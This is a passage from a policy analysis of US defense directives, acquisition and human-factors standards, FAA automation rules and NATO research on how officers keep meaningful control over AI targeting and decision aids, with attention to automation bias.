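| A munition that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it or the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
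| Headquarters software that only recommends targets | Probably not | No |

The general phrase has the most force in the senior review, shown in the last column. Before the military fields one of these weapons, three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. No official at that level has to verify this for an aid that recommends targets. The services must still follow the design, training and testing clauses for semi-autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation assesses the systems on that office's oversight list.

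A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The students in Skitka's study also controlled every decision, yet they followed most of the wrong prompts. If an officer did the same with a targeting aid, the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review. As a result, senior officials give the least scrutiny to whether operators can catch the machine's errors in the weapons that most depend on their doing so, though the department may reasonably want those officials to concentrate on machines that can attack without approval.

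A working group with members from policy, acquisition, engineering, law, AI and testing supports the officials who conduct the review. From an HSI point of view, it is strange that the group does not include the under secretary for personnel and readiness, who sets training policy for these same weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the policy's scope by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) instead favors updating the existing definitions. If the department did treat such software as a weapon, an aid that only recommends would presumably count as a semi-autonomous system, subject to the interface, training and testing clauses but not the senior review.

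### The AI ethical principles

Other policies govern decision aids outside the directive. DoDI 5000.95, the HSI instruction, covers programs that buy them, and the law of war applies to any strike based on their advice. The five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020 also cover the department's AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Three of these principles are relevant to operators and interfaces.

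The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they use. It extends the undefined word "appropriate" from weapons to every planning tool. It also makes operators responsible for a bad recommendation without requiring anyone to give them a way to recognize it.

The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it operates, with auditable methods and documentation. Operators gain this understanding mostly through training.

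The "governable" principle calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is harder to know when to switch off a decision aid than a visibly misbehaving weapon, because a wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one. If a headquarters has cut its staff because the software ranks the targets, switching it off may also leave too few people to do the work.

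In 2021 the department followed the principles with a memo setting out six tenets of responsible AI. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a review of how projects were applying the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials on ten projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

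The review covered ten of more than 300 projects, so its results do not establish a rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four admitted to a gap in the requirements, and a principle binds a contractor only if it appears there. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction. In February 2026, the division that teaches programs about the tenets had three of the ten people it was authorized to hire.

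### The 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for annual reviews after that. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit a broader policy of faster adoption. No update was publicly known by late October, though the department may have issued one without announcing it.

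The memorandum never mentions human judgment, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This could be a useful standard for a decision aid because a person who monitors outcomes learns how often the advice was wrong, though usually only after the strike.

Other parts of the memorandum apply more directly to decision aids than the directive does, because they cover AI across national security, not only in weapons. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to develop a training curriculum that includes the capabilities and limitations of current AI, and to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The curriculum and the testing methods could each address over-reliance, but the memorandum does not specify that they should.

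In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from a human initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, it also warns the military against depending too heavily on AI outputs without human control. The directive has no comparable warning about over-reliance.

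A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. On 25 June, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". These statements go further than the directive, which does not require a human in the loop. Neither addresses how well the person deciding can check what the agents produce.

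### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The clearest statutory text on the directive concerns waivers of the senior review, which the deputy secretary may grant in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a section to title 10 of the US Code requiring the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. It appears to be section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which would make it already law. The notice requirement does not define human judgment, and it does not affect aids that only recommend targets, because they need no senior review and therefore no waiver.

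The proposals for fiscal year 2027 are more ambitious. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill, *S. 4784* (2026), that includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

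The Senate bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This goes further than the directive, which requires a design that allows people to use judgment but does not require the department to make sure they do. The directive's wording allows for an officer who approves everything the software proposes, but such an officer would be a problem under the bill. To know whether it was complying, the department would need some way to tell an approval based on judgment from an automatic one.

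The bill does not include that test and leaves "appropriate" undefined. Most of its additions are features of the machine: supervision by operators, ways to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, monitoring data for the controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. If those records also captured what the operator did with each recommendation, a program could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates from real use, at least where someone later established what the target was.

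The committee also proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It might have given the Patriot crews the warning they lacked, if its contents had reached the people who train operators. The bill leaves realistic testing to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's budget request for the year.

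It is uncertain whether the final law will cover decision aids. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the proposed language would bring some kind of governance to the decision-support systems the military had used to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Those requirements would cover a decision aid built into a weapon, but not necessarily one used at a headquarters.

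Senator Mark Kelly, whose bill supplied part of the Senate text, wanted to put the 2023 directive into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that his amendment would in effect override the June memorandum by stopping the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A defense secretary would find the directive harder to weaken if it were law. But it permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, so making it law would not by itself keep a person in the kill chain.

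The House committee's version would separately require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. MeriTalk reported after the June committee votes that each chamber still had to pass its own bill before the two could negotiate a compromise for the president to sign.

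## What the standards and acquisition policy require, 2011 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 binds the Defense Department but not its suppliers, so a program office that wants a contractor to build for human judgment has to find or write contract requirements. It can start from a set of human-factors documents, most of which the department and SAE International wrote or revised between 2011 and 2023. These documents cover workload in fair detail, but they cover automation bias only by implication, in broad clauses on human error. The clauses closest to decision aids do not require trust calibration.

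### Who has to follow which document

DoD Directive 5000.01 and DoDI 5000.95 (2022) apply only to officials and place no direct requirements on a company building a decision aid. The directive, the department's main acquisition policy, requires HSI planning to begin early in a program's life, in a passage quoted on the Department of War's HSI page. The instruction makes the program manager responsible for that planning. According to the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, the manager must both plan for HSI and carry it out. The department's HSI Guidebook advises on how to do the work and adds no requirements.

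DoDI 5000.95 lists automation as one design consideration, requires designers to minimize workload-intensive tasks, and calls for "feasible metrics". A manager could apply each of these in ways that help or harm an officer who has to check a decision aid's answers. Checking is itself a workload-intensive task, and the easiest way to reduce that workload is to skip the check. The manager could measure the over-reliance rate or the hours of training completed. Training hours are much easier to collect, and the phrase "feasible metrics" gives no reason to prefer the harder measure.

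Contractors follow three other documents when their contracts cite them. MIL-STD-46855A (2011) covers their human engineering work, SAE6906A covers their wider HSI work, and MIL-STD-1472 covers the equipment they deliver.

SAE6906A, the December 2023 revision, is the newest standard. According to SAE International's summary, the 2019 edition described the Defense Department's approach to HSI programs, while the revision sets out what contractors must do. SAE (2023) also numbered every "shall" statement in an appendix to make tailoring easier. Another appendix matches the requirements to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, the department's set of separate routes for buying such things as software, major weapons and urgently needed equipment. With the numbering, a program office can easily strike out a long list of requirements in one line of a contract, and anyone who compares the contract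 with the appendix can see exactly what the office removed. The scope statement does not mention automation, trust or workload.

Revision G of MIL-STD-1472 came out on 11 January 2012 and ran to 381 pages, according to PPI's catalogue entry, *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012). The Department of Defense (2019) later issued a change notice to it. The purpose clause provides for "full consideration of inherent human capabilities and limitations" within the "trade space", the range of options among which designers trade one quality for another. Designers therefore weigh human limits against cost, weight and speed, and the clause does not rank them.

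Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), another catalogue entry, lists revision H as current, dated 15 September 2020 and 456 pages long, about a fifth longer than revision G. Neither catalogue shows a later revision or a change notice to H, nor does the version list on EverySpec, a third-party site that hosts military standards. Revision H predates the public release of ChatGPT by two years.

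### The contractor's analysis

*MIL-STD-46855A* requires contractors to work down from the mission to individual tasks. Under clause 4.1.1, they identify the functions the system must perform, decide which should go to people, hardware or software, and break every function that involves a person into tasks. For each task, they work out what the person must achieve, how critical the task is and under what conditions the person will do it. They must quantify task requirements where possible. They must also identify any gap between the required performance and what the intended users can do, and a way to reduce it.

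Before anyone builds a screen, this procedure could expose over-reliance on an aid that labels aircraft. Suppose the contractor lists "reject a wrong label" as a task, and the program requires officers to succeed 90% of the time. The students in Skitka's study rejected wrong prompts only about 35% of the time. If officers did no better, the analysis would show a gap of 55 percentage points, and the contractor would have to propose a remedy, though the clause does not require the remedy to work. But if the contractor lists only "review the label and approve", the analysis would not cover how often officers reject wrong labels, so the contractor would have no gap to report.

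The workload analysis that MIL-STD-46855A requires depends on the task list in the same way. Suppose an aid labels 60 contacts an hour, and an officer needs 90 seconds to check each label against the contact's altitude, speed and transponder code. Checking them all would take 90 minutes every hour, so the officer could check at most 40. A contractor that counts only the two seconds it takes to press "approve" would report two minutes of work an hour, or about 3% of the officer's time. Both calculations could be arithmetically correct, and a contractor could claim either one as a workload analysis.

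In its one requirement that directly mentions decisions, MIL-STD-46855A obliges the contractor to provide "adequate decision support" where people must decide under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress. The wording reflects a concern that people will have too little help. An AI aid can appear to meet the requirement just by being present, although people are least able to check the aid under those same conditions. A program office could argue that support is inadequate if it misleads people who are too busy to verify it. That interpretation is sensible, but the contractor has not agreed to it unless the contract states it explicitly.

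Clause 4.1 offers a more promising route. It requires contractors to achieve the "required effectiveness of human performance", and notes that such requirements are often implicit in those for reliability and maintainability. The same can be true of accuracy. Suppose a contract requires the officer and the aid together to label 95% of aircraft correctly, as friend or foe, and the aid alone is right 90% of the time. Let *o* be the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate. With only two labels to choose from, an officer who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one, and the other way round, so:

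joint accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − *u*) + 0.1 × (1 − *o*)

This contract limits over-reliance, although it does not mention trust. If the officer never rejects a correct label, joint accuracy reaches 95% only if *o* is 50% or less. If the officer rejects 2% of the correct labels, *o* must be 32% or less. At the students' rate of 65%, the pair would reach at most 93.5% and fail.

The limit has no effect if the contractor can meet the 95% requirement by improving the aid. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the officer can approve everything and the system passes. The program would then have bought an accurate system in which the officer exercises no judgment. That might be acceptable for sorting cargo, but it would not fit a policy on the use of force.

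Clause 4.1.1 also requires that analyses "remain current with the design effort". This requirement is useful for AI because a retrained model can make different mistakes even when its interface is unchanged. During development, a program office could reasonably insist on a new analysis after retraining. Once the system is in service, its right to do so depends on whether the contract treats model updates as design work.

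### Screens under revision H

Revision H's main rules for software are in section 5.17, on information systems. Astro UXDS is a kit of menus, buttons and other screen parts for building space software, and its *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces these rules clause by clause, with the developers' assessment of how well their own product complies. Section 5.17 covers the forms, prompts, maps and message windows through which officers would use many decision aids, but it has no rule on trust. The standard may cover trust elsewhere, since 5.17 refers designers to clause 5.12.3 for the displays of automated systems.

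The section's long part on error management is almost entirely about the user's mistakes. The computer must check what the user types, explain what is wrong in neutral language and allow corrections. No clause there deals with a user who needs to catch the computer's mistake.

The standard's rules on default values could make over-reliance worse. "To reduce user workload", software must offer default values where feasible and let the user accept one with a single keystroke. The user must also be able to accept a series of defaults. If a designer treats an aid's recommendations as defaults, the screen will show "hostile" in the identity field, and agreeing will be the officer's fastest option. The user must be able to replace a default, but the standard sets no speed requirement for that. The rules are sensible for ordinary data entry, such as a form that fills in today's date, which is probably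 what the committee had in mind. A program office can exclude recommendations from them when it tailors the standard.

Clause 5.17.9.6 raises a similar problem with speed. It requires that accurately completing a standard time-sensitive action take no longer than on an equivalent older system. A program that adds a checking step, such as having officers record their own view before they see the aid's output, may well make the action take longer. The program's best defense is that the clause compares times for accurate completion, but this would be hard to argue without data on how often crews made errors on the old system.

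Other clauses would help. Section 5.17 requires software to display the consequences of a destructive typed command before it takes effect, so that the user can confirm or cancel it. The rule was probably written to prevent data loss, but if it had been applied to the order that made the Patriot launchers "ready" in 2003, the officer would have seen a warning that a battery in automatic mode was about to fire. Another clause requires coding, such as color or symbols, to mark unusual values on a screen. A program could extend that requirement to cases unlike those the developers tested.

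The rules on alerts are less detailed. Displays that combine several kinds of information must alert users before something becomes critical, and flashing should be reserved for mission-critical events. Section 5.17 sets no limit on false alarms, even though Parasuraman and Riley explained in 1997 why people start to ignore alarms that are often false.

The standard's clause on speech recognition is the one that best fits modern AI. Designers "should" use speech recognition when errors have low consequences, users can easily identify and correct them, use is infrequent, and users can switch to another method. The clause is only a recommendation. Speech recognition is a statistical technology that makes mistakes its users cannot fully predict, and the standard deals with this by limiting where it should be used. A similar rule for decision aids would keep them away from high-stakes decisions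 that are hard to check. Such a rule is unlikely to become binding because it would exclude much of what the Pentagon wants AI for.

Section 5.17 gives exact figures for things engineers know how to measure. In critical systems, an error message must appear within 0.2 seconds and the answer to a complex inquiry within 10 seconds. A language model could fail the 10-second limit because it is slow, but not because users wrongly believe it most of the time.

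### The audit

| Document | Binding force | Trust calibration | Automation bias | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-1472G (2012, changed 2019) | Binds a contractor if the contract cites it | Purpose clause covers only "human capabilities and limitations" in general | Same general words | Same general words |
| MIL-STD-1472H (2020), section 5.17 | Same, but its "should" and "may" clauses are optional | No clause; users must have access to system status (5.17.9.2) | Interface "should minimize conditions" that contribute to human error (5.17.1.3) | Defaults "to reduce user workload" (5.17.20.2.1); critical real-time messages not by visual display alone when workload is high (5.17.7.2.2) |
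| MIL-STD-46855A (2011) | Binds a contractor if the contract cites it | Contractor must identify gaps between required and available human performance (4.1.1) | Same clause; also "adequate decision support" | Contractor must analyze workload |
| SAE6906A (2023) | Binds a contractor if the contract cites it; every "shall" has a number | Not in the scope statement | Not in the scope statement | Not in the scope statement |
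| DoDI 5000.95 (2022) | Binds program managers, not contractors | "Feasible metrics", which could include reliance | Automation is one design consideration | Designs must minimize workload-intensive tasks |
| HSI Guidebook | Guidance | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

The clauses on workload are stronger than the rest because they at least mention workload, but they are mostly meant to reduce effort. None of those in the table requires a contractor to show that a busy officer still has time to disagree with the aid.

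Only one clause in the table addresses human error in general, and it uses "should". A contractor can therefore comply with revision H without minimizing the conditions that lead people into error, but must let the user accept a default with one keystroke.

### The FAA's rules on trust

Civil aviation regulators faced much the same problem earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which buys and runs the US air traffic control system, published a *Human Factors Design Standard* in 2003 with a chapter on automation. The chapter has separate sections on false alarms, monitoring, function allocation and decision aids, and one called "User acceptance and trust", which shows that a government design standard can address trust explicitly. The FAA reissued the standard in 2016 as HF-STD-001B.

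One of the seven rules in the trust section recommends training users to calibrate their trust, which the FAA explains as learning how reliable the automation is under specific conditions. Another recommends teaching users how the system works, and the discussion under it adds that designers need to correct the false belief that automation is perfect. The FAA also warns that more trust is not always better, because users may overlook errors, and notes that trust usually drops suddenly after a failure and recovers slowly.

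Only two of the seven rules use "shall": automation must not interfere with the user's tasks, and it must provide accurate and reliable information. The rule on calibration uses "should", so the FAA's advantage over the military standards is smaller than the section's title suggests. The FAA also acknowledges a side effect of the binding rule on reliability, which is that people tend to watch automation less carefully when it is consistently reliable.

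The chapter's rules on testing are stronger. The FAA requires tests of automated systems in normal operation and when the automation fails. It separately requires trials in a realistic setting with representative users, to make sure that the automation does not impair their performance or increase their workload. Together, these rules come close to requiring a trial in which a busy crew receives some wrong answers. But a developer could comply with each rule separately, by simulating failures in a laboratory without users and running a user trial in which everything works. A program office that borrows the rules should combine them into one test.

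The FAA also says that users should not have to do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time, because laboratory studies found that people with other work to do become complacent that quickly. It recommends periods of manual control during long automated operation, partly to maintain skills. These rules suit an operator who watches a steady process. An officer who approves a stream of recommendations has more to do, but may not pay closer attention.

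A defense program is free to copy FAA rules into its contracts. The FAA credits a military standard, MIL-STD-1472F, for its requirement that computers test themselves at start-up. Its rules on trust instead cite psychologists, including some whose work Pentagon researchers also use.

### Applying the FAA's rules to a language model

The FAA wrote its guidance for systems such as autopilots and conflict alerts, which do a narrow job and usually fail in recognizable ways. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarize reports or recommend a course of action in plain English. Its wrong answers are often as well written as its right ones. It may also answer a hard question correctly and then get an easier one wrong, or change its answer when the user rephrases the question.

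Under rule 3.8.2 of the FAA chapter, automation failures "shall be made unambiguously obvious to the user". A contractor can do this when a model crashes or loses its connection, but wrong answers are much harder because the model does not reliably detect its own errors. Suppose a contractor adds a second program to check 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and it flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the correct ones. Of the 875 unflagged answers, 20 (2.3%) are wrong. The checker has reduced the hidden errors from 100 to 20, but each of those 20 still breaks the rule, and an officer who sees no flag may well stop checking, which is the error of omission that Skitka studied.

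A program office that takes rule 3.8.2 literally would therefore have to reject every language model. It could instead rewrite the rule as a testable detection rate, such as flagging at least 80% of wrong answers and no more than 5% of right ones. The checker in the example would narrowly pass that test.

The rule on calibration training fits better, but only in part. It assumes that users can learn the conditions in which the automation is unreliable. Some language model errors do follow learnable patterns. For example, models tend to do worse on obscure facts than on common ones. Training on these patterns would help officers sort cases more accurately. But where errors bear no relation to anything an officer can see, training can teach only the average error rate, which did not help the officer in the worked example. A new version of the model may also make earlier training incorrect,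 so the training would have to change with the software.

The FAA's requirement for predictable behavior raises a similar difficulty. A developer can often get a language model to give the same answer to exactly the same question, which lets a tester reproduce results. But this doesn't make the model predictable for an officer who phrases each question slightly differently under pressure.

By contrast, rule 3.7.1 suits language models well. It requires that users be able to monitor automated systems, and the FAA suggests giving them access to the raw data that the automation processes. For a model that summarizes intelligence reports, the screen could show the passages behind each claim. An officer could then see that a report described a truck, not a missile launcher, however confidently the summary was worded. This would work even if nobody could explain how the model produced the summary.

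Reading the passages takes time, though, and can use up much of the time the summary saved. The FAA's testing rule, which forbids an increase in workload, would then count against the feature that makes the errors visible. A model may also cite a passage that does not support its claim, so links beside every sentence can give false reassurance to officers who never open them. A test of this feature should therefore count how often users open the source when the answer is wrong.

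### Whether general clauses are enough

Human-factors engineers could reasonably argue that the military standards need no clause on trust. MIL-STD-46855A applies to every function that involves a person, whatever the technology. Section 5.17 of MIL-STD-1472H requires interfaces to suit the "cognitive processes" of the people who use them, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, is one of the best-documented of those processes. On this view, a contractor that ignores automation bias has already failed to do the work it agreed to.

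Broad clauses also stay useful longer than numerical limits, as the old limits on manual controls showed. If a standard had set a maximum over-reliance rate in 2012, the rate would probably have come from studies of autopilots and gauges, and programs would now be applying it to language models.

Compliance with a broad clause is easy to claim. Astro's developers rated their kit compliant with the rule on cognitive processes and with the recommendation to minimize conditions that contribute to human error. Yet a kit of menus and buttons cannot control what work an officer does with it or how tired the officer is. They rated the kit non-compliant with more concrete rules, including a formula for color contrast and the ban on relying on visual messages alone when workload is high.

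Their ratings are self-assessments, and no contract depended on them. Astro UXDS also acknowledges that compliance often depends on whoever builds the application, so "compliant" may have meant only that their parts do not prevent an application from complying. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because a definite rule gave them a specific requirement that they could fail to meet.

A dispute would probably favor the contractor. If the program office complained that officers accepted too many wrong recommendations, the contractor could reply that it had delivered the required analysis and that the contract set no limit on such errors. US courts usually interpret a hidden ambiguity in a contract against the side that drafted it, which here is normally the government. The office might still win if it could show that the analysis had left out an obvious task. It would be less likely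 to win if it rejected finished software because it disliked the result.

General clauses are therefore most useful early. While the contractor is still analyzing tasks, a program office with a good human-factors engineer can cite clause 4.1.1 and send back a task list that omits catching the aid's errors. By final acceptance, the same clause gives the office little to measure against. An office without such an engineer may not notice the omission at either stage, and the contractor has little commercial reason to point it out.

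A program office can close much of the gap by adding one sentence that makes "detect and reject a wrong recommendation" a critical task. Clause 4.1.1 would then require the contractor to determine the performance needed, quantify it where possible and report whether the intended users can achieve it. Supporting that report would take trials with trained officers and a realistic supply of wrong recommendations, and contractors would include the cost of those trials in their bids.

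## NATO research on trust and human control, 2018 to 2026

A contractor analyzes an officer's ability to reject bad advice only if somebody lists it as a task. NATO researchers have listed what a person needs in order to control an AI system, in much more specific terms than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The list is not binding, and it covers trust and time more than automation bias.

The work belongs to the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), a forum in which allied and partner countries pool defense research. HFM-247 and HFM-300 covered human-autonomy teaming, in which people and machines share a task. HFM-322, a workshop, and HFM-330, a four-year research group, covered meaningful human control. HFM-377 was a symposium in Amsterdam in 2024.

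The report of NATO STO's HFM-330 group, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026. The group's members included scientists from the US Air Force's research laboratory, NASA and institutes in six other countries. One member, Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, set out much of the group's thinking at the Amsterdam symposium in a paper with McNeish, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The paper draws on a 2024 draft of the report, so some details may have changed before the report was published.

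### What the researchers mean by control

The campaign group Article 36 popularized the term "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. Several governments at the UN talks have objected that it is too ambiguous to use in law or policy. Boardman and McNeish collect the proposed alternatives in a table of words that can be combined into dozens of phrases, such as "sufficient human supervision" and "appropriate human judgment".

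An earlier NATO team, which Boardman also worked on, distinguished meaningful control, which meets legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which gets good military performance from the system. The two often go together. For example, a crew that shoots down its own side's aircraft has failed to exercise either. But they can also conflict, because an officer who carefully checks every label during a missile attack may meet the legal obligations but act too slowly to save the base.

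Under HFM-330's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices "in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. The earlier team referred to enabling "the best possible operational outcomes". The newer wording suits decision aids better because it explicitly counts stopping a mistake as control.

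The opposite is nominal control, a term used more recently at the UN. A nominal controller is in the system mostly to satisfy a policy, and lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens. An officer who has time only to press "approve" is probably a nominal controller. Such a person may also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

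### Six dimensions of control

The earlier team also divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree, and HFM-330 built on them. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change the system's behavior, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The 1988 and 2003 shootdowns show that assessing these dimensions is more informative than asking only whether a human was in charge.

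| Dimension | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | Hornet, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The captain could hold fire | The crew could hold fire | The officer could leave the launchers on standby |
| Ability to change the system's behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About a minute | Probably very little, for a suspected ballistic missile |
| Understanding of the situation | The crew thought a climbing airliner was a descending fighter | The crew thought an aircraft was a missile | The staff were still working out what the track was |
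| Understanding of the system | A sailor probably picked up another aircraft's code | The crew had little training on false alarms | The officer did not grasp what "ready" meant for a battery in automatic mode |
| Ability to predict the system | Not a main factor | The crew apparently expected the label to stand | The officer did not expect a launch |

In all three cases the people had the first two dimensions, since they could have held fire and the equipment would have obeyed. Most of what they lacked is in the lower half of the table. A program that treats an operator's veto button as sufficient for human control has dealt with only the easier half of the problem.

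The entries are judgments made with hindsight, and the dimensions overlap. The officer in the Hornet case failed to predict the launch because he misunderstood the system, so counting these as two separate failures would make the framework look slightly better than it is. The *Vincennes* also fits awkwardly, because its crew misread the situation despite having more time than the Patriot crew and a system that displayed the correct altitude. The framework classifies this as a misunderstanding, but the inquiry's "scenario fulfillment" better explains why it happened.

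The fifth entry is the most useful for decision aids. Boardman and McNeish say that understanding the system includes understanding the "provenance, quality and accuracy" of its information and the rationale for its recommendations. This goes beyond the US directive's clause on feedback about a system's status. A Patriot crew that understood the accuracy of the system's labels would have known how loose its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were.

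### Why the group looks beyond the machine

HFM-330 treats control as a feature of a whole socio-technical system, meaning the equipment and the people, organizations and rules around it. One reason is that supervisory control, in which a person watches a machine and steps in when it goes wrong, often fails. Boardman and McNeish describe four kinds of failure: an enemy may jam the communications link, the threat may arrive too quickly, one person may have too many systems to supervise, or the system may produce more information than anyone can take in.

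If nobody can intervene while a system is operating, people have to exercise control beforehand. A commander can limit where, when and how the system operates, choose its responses to foreseeable events, and set the conditions under which it must abort. The captain's advance settings on an Aegis ship are an example. Researchers have proposed more formal versions, including "advance control directives", modelled on the medical directives in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they became unable to communicate.

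Prior control depends on how well people foresee the situations a system will face. Boardman and McNeish say it must account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies if control is to be meaningful. Patriot's classification rules were also a kind of prior control, since people had decided years earlier which flight paths should count as a missile's. Those people had not foreseen a war in which friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The crew in 2003 worked under these rules without knowing much about them.

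For a decision aid, prior control could mean deciding in advance which questions the aid may answer. A commander might allow it to label aircraft over the sea, where developers had tested it thoroughly, but switch the labels off near a busy civilian airport. This would help the officer who cannot tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, because someone with more time and better data would already have sorted some of them. It would not help with unfamiliar cases that nobody expected.

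The other reason is that many people affect what an operator can do, as Jurriaan van Diggelen argues in work summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who has chaired several NATO groups on the subject and was a member of HFM-330, also argues that a principle of human control will be effective only if more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation support it. In 2020 the UK gave the UN talks a diagram of the points in a weapon's life at which people can exert or enable control. The diagram, known in the field as the "sunrise" diagram, shows six stages surrounded by influences such as regulation and standards.

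HFM-330 broadens the view further with its "holistic bowtie model", which, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, links human-machine systems to organizations and societies, and then to larger systems such as Earth and space. A program manager can act more easily on the links nearer the middle than on those to Earth and space. For example, a headquarters that cuts its checking staff loses some control over an aid even if the software stays the same.

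Spreading control so widely risks letting everyone blame someone else. The contractor can blame the training, the trainers can blame doctrine, and the doctrine writers can blame the contractor. A framework by Verdiesen and colleagues, which Boardman and McNeish consider perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature, makes the gaps easier to see. Its grid has three layers (governance, socio-technical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). For example, function allocation and human factors assessments go in the socio-technical layer before deployment, and the analysis of critical incidents goes in the same layer afterwards. A ministry could write a name in each of the nine cells, but the framework does not require it to.

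### Six stages in a system's life

The group's framework has six stages. A change in policy or a move to a new theater may send a system back to design and testing, so the stages are not a strict sequence. The last column of the table illustrates each stage with an aid that labels aircraft. These examples are not the group's recommendations.

| Stage | What happens to human control | Example for an aid that labels aircraft |
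|---|---|---|
| Culture, operational environment, law, policy and doctrine | Leaders make decisions that affect every other stage | Decide whether an officer may fire on the aid's label alone |
| Design and development | Engineers analyze tasks, allocate functions and write requirements | Decide who compares the label with the aircraft's altitude and speed |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Testers assess whether the human role suits every intended use | Include friendly aircraft that the aid mislabels |
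| Training, rehearsal and mission planning | Crews learn the system's limits in the theater where they will use it | Brief crews on local flight paths that confuse the aid |
| Mission execution | Commanders and operators monitor, intervene and set limits | Switch off the labels in airspace that developers never tested |
| Debrief | Units review how people used the system, and report problems | Compare the labels officers accepted with what the aircraft turned out to be |

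Boardman and McNeish say that design has the most apparent, and potentially the greatest, effect on the human role. They cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who argues that control over design is stricter than control during use, because a person who is supposed to intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. They recommend treating the loss of human involvement as a risk in its own right. The program would regularly review the function allocation, the design and the usability test results to update its assessment of that risk. This advice is useful because programs already keep risk registers, in which each risk normally has an owner.

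Testers usually check whether a system complies with its requirements. The two authors also want them to check whether the human role is appropriate across the full range of uses the buyers have in mind. A system could meet its requirements and still fail this second check. Patriot's largely automatic operation, for example, would have seemed quite suitable in a test built around heavy missile attacks.

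The debrief stage addresses a gap in the American documents, which leave it unclear whether retraining a model after delivery requires a new analysis. HFM-330's framework calls for feedback throughout the system's life, particularly after a model is retrained or moved to a new environment. It also calls for a way to report concerns about an AI's performance, its misuse or the loss of human control. Patriot's developers knew of the problem, and the difficulty was getting word of it to the crews.

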